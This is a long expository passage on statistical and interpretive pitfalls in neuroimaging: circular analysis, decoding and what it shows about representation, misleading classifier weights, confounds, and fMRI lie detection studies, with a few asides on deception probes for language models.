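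Several replies appeared in the same journal issue. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager defended the studies. They argued that searching the whole brain for voxels that correlate with a trait is a valid one-step test, and that plotting the correlation afterwards only describes the result. Their simulation suggested that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations in samples of typical size. They accepted that the published correlations were biased, but estimated from Vul and colleagues' survey that the bias was only about 0.12. In their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) also called the attack overstated and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate their results.

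In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues wrote that the surveyed studies had 18 participants on average, but those with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16. They also rejected the estimate of 0.12, which came from comparing the average nonindependent correlation with the average independent one. The independent correlations are probably too high as well, because journals prefer significant results and a correlation well below 0.5 would often not have been significant in such small samples.

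The best evidence on the size of the bias was a single reanalysis by Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford. When they measured a correlation on different runs from those used to select the voxels, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.56. Squaring these figures shows that the share of the differences between people explained by the activity fell from 66% to 31%. One case cannot establish a typical figure. Yarkoni blamed the inflated correlations more on small samples than on biased selection. Vul and colleagues agreed that the largest correlations came from small studies, whether or not the analysis was independent, but thought that small samples and biased selection made each other's effects worse.

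Lieberman and colleagues had a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists somewhere in the brain, and Vul and colleagues accepted it for searches that properly correct for the number of tests. The defence does not cover claims about how strong the correlation is, which researchers had also made. In 2005 Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute wrote that cingulate activity accounted for 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16% for a neuroticism questionnaire. Only the 74% figure came from voxels selected for their correlation, so the comparison was unfair. Effect size matters even more for a lie detector, because its value depends on how often it is right.

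### The dead salmon

The scan of a dead fish that people often cite as an example of double dipping concerned a different mistake. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a salmon about 18 inches long that "was not alive at the time of scanning". They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling.

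They then compared the scans taken during the photographs with those taken during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, with a minimum cluster of three voxels, they found activity in the salmon's brain cavity and in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, both clusters disappeared, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 5% to 25%.

The error here is uncorrected multiple comparisons. A typical fMRI volume has 130,000 voxels, so a threshold with a false positive rate of one in a thousand will produce about 130 false positives. The standard software already included corrections, but not everyone applied them. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used corrections, as did only 9 of 42 posters at a conference.

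Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the number of false voxels selected, but it does not remove the bias from a second measurement of those voxels in the same data. In the simulation with conditions A to D, the search was properly corrected and the second measurement was still biased. Bennett and colleagues note that researchers can use a looser threshold to select a region if they then test it on separate data. Failing to correct and reusing the data often occur together. If a search doesn't correct for the number of tests, a second analysis of the same voxels can look like confirmation, although it only repeats the first.

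### How to avoid double dipping

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend avoiding selection where possible, by testing every voxel and correcting for the number of tests. If a study needs a region of interest, the researchers should try to show that their test is independent of the selection. If they can show this, they should use all the data for both steps. Otherwise they should select the region on one part of the data and test it on another.

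For fMRI, they suggest selecting on the odd runs and testing on the even ones. Both parts can come from the same people, because only the noise has to be independent. A study that uses a decoder can select the voxels and train the classifier on the same part. With cross-validation, researchers have to repeat the selection in every round without that round's test data. This is cumbersome because the selected voxels change each time, but selecting once at the start would repeat the error in the first demonstration. The same rule applies to choosing the layer that a probe reads.

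A smaller test set can make real effects harder to detect, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues argue that the data used for selection yield a more specific hypothesis, which takes less data to test. The test stays valid only if nobody adjusts the selection after seeing the result and then tests again on the same data.

Vul and colleagues also recommend splitting the data, or choosing the region without looking at the questionnaire scores. If neither is possible, researchers could in principle simulate how the selection affects the result and correct for it, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. As a last resort, they suggest publishing the biased figures and marking them as biased. They also suggest running the complete analysis on random data. If random data produce an apparent effect, the analysis has an error, but finding no effect doesn't prove that the analysis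 is sound.

Many researchers thought they could safely select and test on the same data if the selection and test contrasts were orthogonal. A contrast is a weighted sum of the responses to different conditions, and two contrasts are orthogonal if the products of their matching weights add up to zero. A + B has the weights (1, 1) and A − B has the weights (1, −1), so the sum is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Selecting voxels by their total response, A + B, therefore seems to give neither condition an advantage when researchers test A − B.

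But selecting voxels by A + B does bias A − B if there is more data for one condition. Suppose that an experiment has 150 scans of A and 50 of B, that neither condition has any effect, and that the noise in each scan is independent with variance σ². The noise in the average for A then has variance σ²/150, and the noise in the average for B has variance σ²/50, which is three times as large. Voxels with a high A + B are therefore mostly those where noise happened to raise B. The covariance of A + B and A − B is σ²/150 − σ²/50, which is negative, and their correlation is −0.5. Among the 1% of voxels with the highest A + B, B will appear to exceed A by about 1.3 standard errors on average.

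The condition that the contrasts have to meet is therefore

c₁ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c₂ = 0

where c₁ and c₂ are the weights used for selection and testing, and X is the design matrix, which records what condition applied at each moment. In the example, the left side equals 1/150 − 1/50. Even this is not quite enough for fMRI, because noise in one scan carries over into the next, and the full condition has to account for that as well. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked this on 200,000 simulated series of noise, from which they kept the 1% with the highest A + B. The test of A − B was unbiased when the design was balanced and the noise independent. It became biased when they gave one condition more data or made the noise carry over strongly. Unequal conditions are hard to avoid when researchers sort trials by what people did, for example into right and wrong answers.

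### When known facts return as discoveries

Separate test data protect against fitting noise, but not against a wider kind of circularity that Rubinov (2023) describes in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. Researchers propose a new feature of the brain and test it against a null model that leaves out something they already know. If the known fact explains the new feature, the test will almost always succeed, and the researchers will mistake what they already knew for a discovery. Rubinov compares this to a photograph of a duck that looks like a winged hare because the duck is throwing back its head. Someone who ignores what is known about ducks may take the photograph as evidence for winged hares.

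Network neuroscience treats brain regions as points and the connections between them as links. It is well established that sensory and motor regions of the cortex form clusters, and that some other regions have unusually many connections. Researchers have proposed further features, such as a "core" of highly connected regions that might integrate information across the brain. Rubinov argues that clusters and highly connected regions together already produce such cores.

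Rubinov gives a worked example using an artificial network and an invented feature, a core of regions that need little stimulation to activate. The strength of this core was 3.02 on an arbitrary scale. Rubinov first compared it with random networks that kept both the clusters and each region's number of connections. Their median was 3.00, which was not significantly different (p = 0.36). Random networks that kept the numbers of connections but not the clusters had a median of 2.72, which was significantly different (p < 0.01). The same core looked like a new finding only when the random networks did not keep the clusters.

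Rubinov searched ten journals for network studies published between 2014 and 2018. Of the articles found, 61% used a model of the relevant kind, and 56% of those contained at least one circular analysis in this sense. Rubinov extrapolated from this to more than three thousand affected studies over a decade. That estimate is rough because it extends one person's reading of ten prominent journals to a whole field, and the reading required judging what researchers already knew. Like Kriegeskorte and colleagues, Rubinov did not assess how many main conclusions were affected.

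Held-out data cannot correct this error, because known facts replicate. A new set of scans has new noise but the same clusters and the same highly connected regions, so the core will appear every time. Measurement artefacts also recur if researchers repeat the measurement under the same conditions. Researchers can account for a known fact by including it in the comparison, as the random networks with the clusters did. For an artefact, recording new data under different conditions can help. A probe that responds to the word "deceptive" in its training prompts will also do well on held-out prompts if the word appears in the deceptive ones and not in the honest ones.

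## Decoding information the brain may not use, from 2001

Held-out data can show that a property is decodable from brain activity, but not that the brain uses that information. Many researchers still treated decoding as a way to find out what a brain region represents.

In 2001 Haxby and colleagues scanned volunteers as they looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles. Earlier studies had compared average levels of activity and identified one patch of the temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, as a module for processing faces. Haxby's group instead compared patterns of activity. They split the data in half and checked whether the pattern for faces in one half resembled the pattern for faces in the other more than it resembled the patterns for other objects. They could still tell faces from other objects after leaving the fusiform face area out of the analysis.

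Averaging can hide such a pattern. If faces produce activity of 3 and 1 in two voxels and houses produce 1 and 3, both average 2, but a classifier can easily separate them. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007), in *Analyzing for Information, Not Activation, to Exploit High-Resolution fMRI*, built a research programme on this difference and defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

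In 2005, Haynes and Rees, and separately Kamitani and Tong, reported that they could decode the tilt of striped patterns from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most visual input. This was surprising because a typical voxel should respond about equally to every tilt. V1 neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns, which are spaced about 2 mm apart in humans. A voxel is usually wider than that, so it should mix neurons with different preferences. Kamitani and Tong suggested that their approach could be extended to many kinds of mental content.

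### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the principle behind such hopes: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. The dictum therefore takes us from what a classifier can extract to what the brain uses. Researchers seldom spelled out why this should work, so Ritchie and colleagues rebuilt the argument for them:

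1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from the activity, then the activity contains information about them.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it, since otherwise the rest of the brain couldn't do so either.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format that the rest of the brain can use.
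4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals closely enough that whatever the classifier can extract, the brain can probably use.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the activity probably represents it.

Inferring what the brain represents from what a linear classifier can decode depends mostly on the claim that such classifiers resemble the brain's own readout. This claim has some basis because a simple model of a neuron also computes a weighted sum of its inputs. It also explains why researchers distrusted nonlinear classifiers. The signals leaving the eye contain all the visual information the brain gets about an object, but not in a format that the next neuron could use to recognise it. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier might still recognise the object from those signals, but nobody would conclude from this that the eye represents the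 object's identity.

Suppose that two voxels have the values (0, 0) or (1, 1) in one condition and (0, 1) or (1, 0) in the other. A linear classifier can't fully separate the conditions because no straight line divides them, but a nonlinear classifier can do so perfectly by checking whether the two values are equal. Many researchers thought that using only linear classifiers would limit them to information that a neuron could read in one step. Some defined a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activity could read it out.

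Ritchie and colleagues reject this step. A linear classifier may work like a neuron, but nothing restricts it to the information neurons use. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy" because training finds any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whatever the source of the difference.

A linear classifier can distinguish two conditions accurately even when each voxel carries little information. Suppose the conditions differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in each of 100 voxels, with independent noise in each. A classifier that uses one voxel is right about 54% of the time. If it adds up all 100, the signal is 100 times as large but the noise is only √100 = 10 times as large, so the conditions differ by two standard deviations and the classifier is right about 84% of the time. This accuracy doesn't depend on whether any neuron adds up those signals. In fMRI, no neuron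 could add up the voxel values, because they are measurements of blood oxygen.

A decoder can succeed even when the information does not lie in a pattern. Ritchie and colleagues cite a simulation in which Davis and colleagues generated a signal with only one dimension. The standard analysis of average activity missed the signal, but a decoder found it reliably.

### What do orientation and motion decoders read?

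V1 is a good place to test the dictum because researchers know a great deal about what its neurons do. They agree that V1 represents orientation, and decoders can extract orientation from it, but there are at least three explanations of how the decoders do so.

One explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more columns for some tilts than for others, and the classifier adds up these small imbalances. If so, the decoder uses the columns, though indirectly. Another explanation involves V1's map of the visual field, in which neighbouring places in the scene activate neighbouring areas of cortex. Many parts of this map respond a little more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Vertical stripes would then produce extra activity in the parts of the map for the areas above and below the centre, and horizontal stripes in those for the left and right. These differences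 extend over many voxels, so fMRI can detect them without resolving any columns. Other researchers pointed to the edges of the striped patch, where different tilts produce different patterns of activity. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues later found that decoding doesn't depend on these edges, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

V1 represents orientation, but if the classifier relies on the map or the edges, its score is not evidence of that. In a region that researchers know less about, they would have no way to notice this problem.

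Motion is a clearer case because decoding points to the wrong region. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, and neuroscientists regard the area as specialised for motion. Fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction of motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Wang and colleagues later found a directional bias in the responses of V1 and neighbouring V2 and V3 that is absent from V5/MT+ and seems to explain the gap.

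This result also counts against a weaker version of the dictum, on which only the most decodable region represents the property. Seymour and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, noting that the two regions may be organised differently. In *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013) simulated fMRI data and found that decoding scores rise when the signals in different voxels are more strongly correlated, in space or over time. Two regions can therefore get different scores because their signals differ in how correlated they are.

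### Decodable but not read, and read but not decodable

One way to find out whether the brain uses decodable information is to compare people's correct answers with their mistakes. If an answer depends on the information in a region, that information should be weaker when the answer is wrong. In 2007, Williams and colleagues scanned volunteers as they judged the shapes of objects. They could decode the category of shape from both the early visual areas, which map the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects. In the lateral occipital complex, they could decode the category on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. They found no such difference in the early areas.

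*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016) discusses this experiment and describes information as always having a receiver. When a decoder succeeds, the experimenter is the receiver, and the information is only potentially available to the brain. To show that it is actual information, researchers have to show that some other part of the cortex receives it.

The experiment suggests, but does not prove, that people's answers depended on the lateral occipital complex. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard (2021) point out in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* that, in general, people also make errors because they are tired or press the wrong button. A lapse of attention could both weaken the pattern in a region and cause a wrong answer, without the weaker pattern causing the error. The result also does not show that the early areas were irrelevant.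 Most visual information reaches the lateral occipital complex through them, so the brain must use their activity in some way. The brain may have to convert the information into another format before using it to answer, and an error could arise during that conversion.

A decoder can also miss information that neurons carry. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single neurons in macaque monkeys. MVPA, short for multivariate (or multivoxel) pattern analysis, is the usual name for such decoding in brain imaging. The researchers showed the monkeys five men's faces, each from five angles, and studied a set of patches in the temporal lobe that respond to faces. They recorded neurons with electrodes in four monkeys and scanned five with fMRI, with one monkey in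 both groups.

Dubois and colleagues could decode the angle of the face from the scans in every patch, which agreed with the recordings from neurons. They could not decode whose face it was, although neurons in the patches nearer the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. In one patch, the same population of neurons encoded both properties, but fMRI revealed only the angle.

Dubois and colleagues attributed this to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that respond most to the same angle tend to sit close together, so a voxel can contain more of one kind than another, whereas neurons that respond most to the same person are scattered. In *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic compares the scanner to a person with poor eyesight, who can see a pile of sand but not the same grains spread over a surface.

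Two later findings complicate the example. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, a 2015 study of 18 people, reports that fMRI could distinguish two famous faces in the human brain, so the failure in monkeys doesn't apply to every region or every set of faces. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, found that responses in these patches that seem to reflect identity depend on local features of the face. So even recording from a single neuron does not settle what it represents. The experiment still supports its main lesson that information may be present when a decoder fails to find it.

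Gessell and colleagues list other reasons why a decoder might fail. Experimenters may have chosen unsuitable pictures, used still images to study a region that responds to moving ones, or used a linear classifier where only a nonlinear one would work. A score at chance shows only that this classifier could not decode the information from these measurements.

### Why a classifier's weights mislead

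*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that the weights of a successful classifier can mislead researchers about where the information came from. A voxel with a large weight may not contain the signal, and a voxel with a weight near zero may contain it.

Their simplest example has two measurement channels, which could be voxels or scalp electrodes. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a distraction, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the distraction. The table gives invented values for four trials.

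| Trial | Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Channel 1 alone cannot separate the trials, because it is higher in trial 2, which has no signal, than in trial 3, which has one. Subtracting channel 2 removes the heartbeat and leaves the signal. The best weights are therefore 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, which are equally large even though channel 2 contains none of the signal.

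The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another example, the two conditions differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best possible linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition to 0.92, from 0.83 with channel 1 alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

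They also give a correction. Instead of asking how the classifier combines the channels, we can ask how strongly each channel varies with the classifier's output. For a linear classifier with weights w, the answer is proportional to

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, which records how much each one varies and how much they vary together. In the table, the covariance with the classifier's output is 0.25 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, so the corrected map puts the signal only where it belongs.

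Haufe and colleagues also simulated a larger case with 64 channels and compared different maps with the true location of the signal. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true map, and two versions that penalised large weights reached 0.65 and 0.76. After the correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The uncorrected maps showed large weights in a corner that contained no signal. These weights reappeared each time the simulation was repeated, so a significance test would have wrongly indicated that the corner contained signal.

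Researchers still use this correction, for instance in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, from 2026. It also applies to some probes. The toy honesty probe doesn't need it, because subtracting one average from another already gives a map of where the two groups differ. A probe fitted by logistic regression, a common alternative, has weights that need correcting before anyone interprets them.

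The corrected map depends on how well the classifier extracted the signal. If another brain process tends to occur with the one under study, the map will include its location too. The map also shows where the signal is present, but the surgeon needs to know where removing tissue would do harm. A region can contain a copy of a signal that the brain never uses, and removing that region might do no harm.

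### Confounds that differ from person to person

Researchers usually try to match their conditions so that, on average, neither is harder or more interesting than the other. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that this precaution can fail when the analysis uses a decoder. Neuroskeptic's *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?* illustrates this with a study in which people imagine apples or bananas, and some find apples harder to imagine while others find bananas harder.

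Suppose a brain region becomes more active whenever a task is hard. Five of ten people find the task harder with apples, and the other five find it harder with the other fruit. The region's activity is therefore one unit higher for apples in the first five people and one unit lower in the rest. The average difference is zero, so a standard analysis correctly shows that the region does not distinguish the fruits. But a decoder is trained separately for each person and can use a difference in either direction. If it is right 80% of the time in every person, the group average is also 80%, because accuracy scores have no plus or minus sign and opposite effects cannot cancel. The researchers might conclude that the region represents types of fruit, when it only responds to difficulty.

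Todd and colleagues found this problem in real data. Several groups had reported that they could decode from the prefrontal cortex which rule a person was following when choosing a response. In a new experiment, Todd and colleagues got the same result with a standard decoder, although the conventional analysis found nothing. On average, people responded equally fast under both rules, but individuals were faster under one rule or the other. When the researchers controlled for these differences, the decoder could no longer identify the rule.

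The experiment shows that the decoding results could not support the claim on their own. It does not prove that the prefrontal cortex contains no information about rules. If representing a particular rule also made someone slower, controlling for speed would remove some of the real signal along with the confound. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) treat this uncertainty about where decoded information comes from as a fundamental limitation of the method in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*.

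### Different codes and overlapping categories

Some studies describe each stimulus by a list of features and test whether these features predict the brain activity it produces. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, argued that a successful prediction does not show that the brain uses the same features, because the prediction can succeed even when the brain represents the stimuli in an entirely different way, provided that the two descriptions are correlated.

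*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, a conference version of the work, demonstrates this with numbers. In decimal notation, thirteen is 13, or one ten and three ones. In binary, it is 1101, or one eight, one four, no twos and one one. The two notations use different digits and units, but fixed rules connect them. For example, the last binary digit is 1 whenever the last decimal digit is odd. In a simulation, Popov and colleagues decoded the binary codes of numbers from their decimal features. If a brain stored numbers in binary, researchers who thought in decimal could predict its codes in the same way and wrongly conclude that the brain uses decimal.

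Gessell and colleagues raise a related problem about categories. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to tell from brain activity whether a pictured thing is living, and concludes that the activity represents life. After she dies, a colleague finds the scans without the labels. All the living things in the pictures happen to be small and all the others large, so the colleague trains a decoder for size. It scores just as well on the same patterns, so the scores give no reason to prefer one interpretation over the other.

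Something similar happened with real data. Haxby and colleagues had decoded bottles, among other objects, from activity in part of the temporal lobe. In 2012 Konkle and Oliva showed that activity in the same area depends on whether an object is normally larger or smaller than a person, and a year later Konkle and Caramazza showed that it also depends on whether the object is animate. The patterns that Haxby's group found for bottles could therefore reflect that the objects were bottles, that they were small, or that they were inanimate.

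The obvious response is to run another experiment with large living things and small non-living ones. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the best approach in practice, but argue that some other category might always coincide with the one the researchers intend. They acknowledge that this is true of almost any measurement. It doesn't make every alternative equally plausible, and an experiment that separates life from size is still progress even if it leaves stranger possibilities open. The objection is strongest against claims based on a single set of stimuli.

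The choice of categories also affects how a decoder classifies something new. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what separates them and ignores what they share. Gessell and colleagues suppose that it has learned to rely on friendliness. It would then label a friendly-looking teddy bear "dog" with high confidence, but would have low confidence in either label for a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, although a rabbit has far more in common with cats and dogs than a toy does. Adding a "neither" category helps, but researchers then have to work out what the classifier has learned to treat as "neither".

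### What decoding is good for

Ritchie and colleagues give six examples of the dictum from leading researchers, in both experiments and reviews, to answer the objection that no careful scientist believes it. The vocabulary persists. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, a 2026 study, describes its decoding as evaluating the "coding" of different types of information. The word "coding" need not imply that the brain uses the information, but it makes it easy to infer that it does.

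A better defence is that many uses of decoding don't depend on the dictum. Kok and colleagues found that when people saw a striped pattern with the tilt they expected, activity in V1 was lower but the tilt was easier to decode. Harrison and Tong decoded a pattern from V1 while people held it in memory. Both results are evidence about when and how V1 takes part in a task, whether or not the decoder used the same signals as the brain.

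Decoding can also be useful purely for prediction. Todd and colleagues objected to inferring that a region represents something because its activity predicts behaviour, but not to the claim that it predicts behaviour. Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals has to be accurate, but we don't need to learn anything about the brain from its weights.

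A lie detector's predictions are reliable only as long as the relationship its classifier learned continues to hold. If a decoder has learned to detect mental effort, it may catch liars in an experiment where lying is hard but miss liars who have rehearsed. Knowing what a decoder detects is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about its accuracy.

### Linking patterns to behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues want to keep decoding but supplement it. Behaviour depends on how the brain uses its own signals, so one option is to check whether a decoder's accuracy matches a person's. Philiastides and Sajda did this with electrical recordings from the scalp and found no significant difference between their classifier's accuracy curves and those of the people they tested.

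Such a match is evidence that the brain uses the information, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough to show this. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone perceives a visual illusion because early processing affects the later processing that produces the perception. It doesn't follow that V1 represents the illusion. More generally, a region may contain information that correlates with what the brain uses but is in the wrong format to guide behaviour.

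They therefore suggest a more demanding test, based on how far apart the patterns for different stimuli lie in voxel space. Psychologists have long described people's judgements in a similar way, with similar things close together and different things far apart. If the brain uses the patterns, a psychological model applied to the distances between them should predict what people do.

In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure the distance between the brain activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, so a dog, a horse and a hammer give three distances. They then compare these distances with how similar people judge each pair to be. Sha and colleagues did this with pictures of animals and objects. In the brain areas that best matched people's judgements, the patterns were arranged along a gradual scale from less to more animate, not in two separate groups. A classifier trained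 to separate animate from inanimate things could have succeeded with either arrangement, so researchers could not have told from its score which one was present.

Another test predicts how quickly people respond. According to signal detection theory, a standard psychological model, a person makes a choice by comparing the evidence with a cut-off. Evidence far from the cut-off makes for an easy decision and a fast response. A linear classifier has a cut-off too, and the distance of a pattern x from its boundary is

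|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues trained classifiers on brain recordings to recognise categories of objects. They found that the further a pattern lay from the boundary, the faster people sorted that object. The classifiers had learned only the categories, not the reaction times, so this was a real prediction.

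These tests make it much less likely that the information is in a format the brain cannot use, because they predict behaviour from that format. But Ritchie and colleagues admit that the results so far do not establish what a region represents. A clear photograph of a dog may produce both a distinct pattern throughout the visual system and a fast answer. Distances in a region that plays no part in the decision would then also predict reaction times. A match between two geometries has the same weakness, since one region could reproduce the arrangement of another without affecting behaviour.

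Later accounts of representation put more weight on what neural activity does. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) hold that calling a pattern a representation is an interpretation of its function. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that the word tends to conflate: whether a neural response is sensitive to a feature, whether it is specific to that feature, whether it stays the same when other features change, and what effects it has downstream. A decoder's score is mainly evidence about sensitivity.

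Gessell and colleagues conclude that good evidence of representation will probably require intervention, such as stimulating neurons with electrodes or controlling them with light. If changing the activity changes what a person or animal does, the activity is more than a by-product. Researchers can rarely do this in people, but they can change an artificial network's activations at will.

Even after an intervention, researchers could disagree about what the activity represents. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel published recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists usually take as proof that these neurons represent the orientation of lines. According to a theory called predictive coding, the same neurons instead signal a mismatch between what the brain expected to see and the input from the eyes. If stimulating such a neuron changed what an animal saw, both theories could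 explain it. To choose between them, researchers would need an experiment with expected and unexpected lines of the same orientation.

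## Lie detection with brain scans, from 2001

Detecting lies with brain scans requires reverse inference, because it means inferring from someone's brain activity that they are lying. The method appealed to researchers because a scan might detect the mental work of lying itself. The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, measures signs of stress such as heart rate and sweating, and honest people can be nervous too. The first peer-reviewed fMRI study of deception appeared in 2001, and by 2006 two American companies were selling brain-scan lie detection.

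### Lies on request

In 2002 Daniel Langleben and colleagues described an experiment in which volunteers received two playing cards and were told to admit having one and deny having the other. The researchers compared brain activity during the lies with activity during the true answers, and attributed the difference to deception. Most later studies used the same design. In a fraud case in the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, the defendant offered a scan as evidence. The court's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) counts 13 studies between 2001 and 2008, with 5 to 31 people in each. Only three tried to distinguish lies from truths in individual people. The others reported group averages, which cannot show how often a scan would be right about an individual.

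One of those three was *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, which Andrew Kozel and colleagues published in 2005. Each volunteer "stole" a ring or a watch from a drawer and hid it in a locker. In the scanner they denied taking either object, so they lied about one and told the truth about the other. According to Scientific American's *Building a Portrait of a Lie in the Brain*, 61 people took part, and the researchers promised a bonus to anyone who concealed the theft. Kozel's team developed the method on 30 of them and tested it on the rest. It identified the stolen object for at least 90% of the people in each group.

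Testing on new people protected the study from double dipping. But everyone had lied about exactly one of two objects, so a guess about which one would have been right half the time, and the study didn't test whether the method could tell if a person was lying at all.

Langleben's group went further in *Telling truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI* (2005) by trying to classify single answers. They were right 78% of the time, and a machine-learning analysis of the same experiment reached 88%. The group designed the cues for lies and truths to be equally noticeable, since a striking cue can raise brain activity by itself. However, the button press for a truthful answer was much rarer than the one for a lie, so the classifiers may have learned to tell a rare movement from a common one.

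The two companies were No Lie MRI, which used Langleben's method, and Cephos, which used Kozel's. No Lie MRI suggested using its scans to combat insurance fraud, increase trust in political leaders, and provide "risk reduction in dating".

A later experiment by Kozel's group included people with nothing to hide. The researchers first ran the mock theft with 36 people and kept the 25 for whom the method had worked. Some then committed a mock act of sabotage while others did not, and all denied it. The scans flagged all the guilty people, but also 67% of the innocent. That gives a Bayes factor of 1/0.67, or 1.5, which is lower than Poldrack's figure of 2.3 for Broca's area and language. If one person in 101 were lying, the test would flag the liar and 67 honest people, so a flag would be right less than 1.5% of the time. Even the perfect detection rate overstates the method's accuracy, because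 the researchers had excluded the 11 people on whom it failed.

### What else could cause the activity?

Martha Farah, one of the critics of the 2007 voter study, published a meta-analysis of the field with colleagues in 2014. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a law and neuroscience briefing by Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016), summarises the meta-analysis, which combined 28 comparisons of lies with truths from 23 studies. Several regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobe and the anterior insula, were active during lies more often than chance would predict, but none was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

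This agreement between laboratories shows that the experiments had something in common, but it may not have been deception. The same regions are active when people plan, pay attention, hold information in mind or suppress a response. Lying usually requires all of these, because the liar must keep track of two versions of events and hold back the true one. But an honest person struggling to remember may also do them, and a practised liar may hardly need to.

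Two experiments tested other explanations by including conditions in which nobody lied. Jonathan Hakun and colleagues asked three people to pick a number between three and eight, then scanned them as they denied having picked it and, in another condition, as they looked at the numbers without answering. In all three people, the chosen number produced more prefrontal and parietal activity than the other numbers in both conditions. Matthias Gamer and colleagues had volunteers memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any item appeared. The memorised items activated the same prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying.

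These results are a serious problem for the mock-theft experiment, because the volunteer had also chosen, handled and hidden the stolen object. A method that detects familiar or important objects would find it just as well as one that detects lies, so a more accurate classifier would not solve the problem.

The volunteers may also not have been lying in the ordinary sense, because the experimenters had told them to say false things and their listeners knew about the arrangement. Kozel and two colleagues admitted in 2008 that such behaviour might "resemble compliance with a cognitive task" more than a free decision to deceive. Researchers who instruct language models to lie face a similar objection.

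Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied people who lied without being told to. They told volunteers that the study was about whether people can foresee the future, and asked them to predict coin flips for money. In some trials, the volunteers kept their predictions private and reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could cheat. Greene and Paxton classed people as dishonest if they reported improbably many wins. In this group, prefrontal activity rose when people took the chance to cheat, but it rose even more when they admitted a loss. A detector that treated prefrontal activity as a sign of lying could therefore flag their honest answers more strongly than their lies. Researchers using this design can tell from an improbable number of wins that someone cheated, but not which of the reported wins were false.

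Lies outside the laboratory differ in other ways. A suspect may have repeated a story for years, whereas the volunteers usually lied about something that had just happened. In one early study, memorised lies produced less activity than unrehearsed ones in every region linked to deception except one associated with memory retrieval. A suspect may also find the truth painful to tell, which could make honesty harder than lying. The volunteers were mostly healthy young adults, and in a study of offenders with antisocial personality disorder, many did not show the usual prefrontal pattern when they lied. People taught how to disrupt the test can greatly lower its accuracy.

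### United States v. Semrau

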